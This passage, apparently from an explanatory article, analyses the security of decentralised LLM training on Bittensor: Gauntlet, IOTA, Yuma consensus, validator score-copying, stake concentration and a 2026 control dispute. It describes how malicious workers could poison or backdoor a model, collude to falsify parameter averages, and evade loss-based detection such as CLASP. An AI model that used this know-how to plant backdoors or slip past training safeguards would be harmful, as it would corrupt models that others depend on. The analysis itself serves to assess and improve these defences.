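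Two rules limit what such an update can do in the first run. The aggregator scales all updates to the same length, so a single worker cannot carry out a model replacement attack. After averaging, the aggregator keeps only the sign of each parameter's change, so no parameter can move by more than the learning rate.

Updates of equal length can still have unequal influence on individual values. If honest updates spread their length evenly over all the values they send, an attacker who concentrates the same length on fewer than one value in $14^2 = 196$ outweighs the other 14 workers on those values, even if they all agree. The published formula in Covenant-72B has no sign step, and the protection comes from scaling updates relative to their median length.

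Gauntlet also relies on one validator far more than on the others. The validator with the most stake supplies both the list of selected workers and the saved copies of the model (checkpoints) from which new workers start. If this validator is malicious, it can put its accomplices on the list or give newcomers an altered model. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could decentralise both tasks.

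The only stakes they describe belong to validators. A worker caught poisoning the model therefore risks its future rewards but no deposit.

### IOTA: paying for work that can be repeated

Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, describe another Bittensor system, which splits one model's layers among the workers so that no worker needs hardware for the whole model. A validator follows a randomly chosen worker, repeats part of its calculations and compares the results by cosine similarity. Workers don't know when they are being checked. They earn a fixed amount for each batch they process.

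This method checks the work instead of judging its effect on the model, as DICE does. A worker that flips labels or adds a backdoor objective would produce different results, and would fail the comparison if the difference were large enough. The drawback is that workers can't improve the training method, which Gauntlet encourages them to do.

IOTA also has a safeguard for combining the workers' parameters. It divides a layer's parameters into one piece for each pair of workers, so fifty workers would require 1,225 pieces. Both members of a pair calculate the average for their piece. A dishonest worker's results will differ from those of every honest partner, which makes the worker stand out.

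Quinque and colleagues say this prevents collusion because workers know only their own assignments. But two colluders can show each other their assignments and agree on a false average for the piece they share. Ten colluders among 50 workers form 45 pairs and so control 3.7% of the layer's parameters, while 25 colluders form 300 pairs and control 24%.

Quinque and colleagues also propose CLASP, which sends each training example along a random path through the layers and records the final loss. They tested it on a toy model with five layers of five workers, where an honest path has an average loss of 4.5 and a malicious worker raises it by 10%. If one worker is malicious, the examples that pass through it have an average loss of 4.95. The average is 4.59 for workers in other layers, since a fifth of their examples also pass through the malicious worker, and 4.5 for honest workers in its own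 layer.

The malicious worker is easy to find here because the simulation assumes that this worker raises the loss. A backdoor that leaves ordinary loss unchanged would not appear in the averages. CLASP was not part of the first release, and Quinque and colleagues call all their results preliminary. IOTA also has a central coordinator, the orchestrator, which assigns layers and decides when to combine parameters.

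### Yuma consensus

Several validators can score the same workers, and *Yuma consensus* is the rule by which Bittensor combines their scores into payments. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, set out the formulas as they stood before February 2025. Every 360 blocks, each validator $i$ has a weight $W_{ij}$ on record for each worker $j$. The blockchain first finds the highest weight that validators with at least half of the stake support:

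$$\bar W_j = \max\Big\{ w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij} \ge w} S_i \ge 0.5 \Big\},$$

where $S_i$ is validator $i$'s share of the stake. It cuts any higher weight down to $\bar W_j$, adds up the weights in proportion to stake, and pays the workers in proportion to these sums.

In this example, validator V3 gives all its weight to its accomplice C, whose work is worthless:

| | Stake | Weight for A | Weight for B | Weight for C |
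|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| V2 | 35% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| V3 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Highest supported weight | | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Worker's share of the payment | | 56% | 44% | 0% |

A stake-weighted average would have given C 25%. The rule therefore stops a minority from good-mouthing an accomplice when the other validators give that accomplice nothing.

It is weaker against bad-mouthing, because it lowers weights that are too high but does not raise those that are too low. Suppose A and B are the only workers, both are honest, and V3, with a quarter of the stake, gives A a weight of 0 and B a weight of 1. A's share is then 45%, instead of the 55% it would have received if V3 had honestly given them 0.55 and 0.45, and B gains the difference.

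Validators earn money through *bonds*. A validator's bond in a worker is its share of the stake-weighted support for that worker, averaged over time, and the validator earns that share of the worker's payment. V3 holds the whole bond in C, but C earns nothing, so V3 earns nothing either. Both would still earn nothing if C were the only good worker and V3 the only honest validator. Yuma consensus, like the scheme of Dong and colleagues, rewards agreement with the majority of the stake.

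In Gauntlet, this consensus affects only the payments. The validator with the most stake still decides, through its list, which updates enter the model, even if the other validators disagree.

### Validators who copy scores

Testing updates requires expensive processors, especially for a model with 72 billion parameters. If the scores are public, a validator can skip the tests and submit the others' most recent scores. The copied scores will usually be close to the consensus, so the copier will earn almost as much as an honest validator with the same stake. If copiers hold most of the stake, a few validators effectively decide all the scores, although the ledger appears to show broad agreement.

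Bittensor counters copying with commit and reveal: validators commit to their scores and reveal them after a delay, so a copier sees only old scores. This helps if the workers' scores change quickly. If A's share was 0.60 when the last scores became public and is now 0.55, the copier's weight is only slightly off, and it loses little. Gauntlet's ratings change slowly by design, so old scores are a good guide to new ones. A longer delay makes copying less accurate, but it also delays the effect of honest scores on payments.

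Lui and Sun suggest discouraging copying by paying validators more for agreeing with the consensus. That would probably encourage copying, because validators who copy can easily agree with the consensus.

### Who holds the stake on Bittensor

Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, analysed 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets. The records cover 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

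These figures make control look more concentrated than it was, because most wallets belonged to workers, whose stake gives them no say in the scores. Among validators alone, the richest 1% still held a median of 66% of the stake, which is very concentrated for a system whose protection depends on an honest majority of stake.

Lui and Sun also measured how strongly rewards correlate with stake and performance. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

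| Correlation | Validators | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

Lui and Sun conclude that rewards depend mainly on stake and only weakly on quality. Validators' rewards depend on stake by design, since the formula for bonds includes it. The conclusion is less secure for workers, because the payment formula contains the validators' stake but not the worker's own. Workers who earn a lot may leave their earnings staked, in which case high rewards would lead to high stakes, not the reverse.

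For validators, "performance" means closeness to the median score, and for workers it means a trust score based on the validators' agreement. Neither shows whether the work was useful. A validator who copied others could have an excellent performance score, while an honest validator who noticed something the others missed could have a poor one.

To make majority attacks harder, Lui and Sun recommend ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile. In their simulation, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. The simulation assumes that wallets stay the same, but a large holder could get around this limit, like the one in DICE, by splitting its stake across several wallets.

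The data ends the day before Bittensor replaced its method of valuing subnets, so the figures may not describe the network on which Covenant-72B was trained. Lui and Sun expect the change to affect decentralisation and call for a new study.

### The dispute over control in 2026

Power on such a network comes from control of its software as well as from stake. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that manages network upgrades. Both men helped write the 2025 paper on Gauntlet.

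Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets, removing the company's power to moderate its community channels, shutting down its subnet infrastructure and selling tokens to put pressure on it. Steeves denied that he can suspend such payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Covenant AI made the accusations publicly and gave them as its reason for leaving, but BTC-Echo's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported at the time that nobody had independently confirmed them.

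If Dare is right about the upgrades, an honest majority of stake would not be enough to protect workers, because a few people could change the rules that turn validators' scores into payments. Lui and Sun would not have detected this, because they measured only how stake and rewards are distributed.
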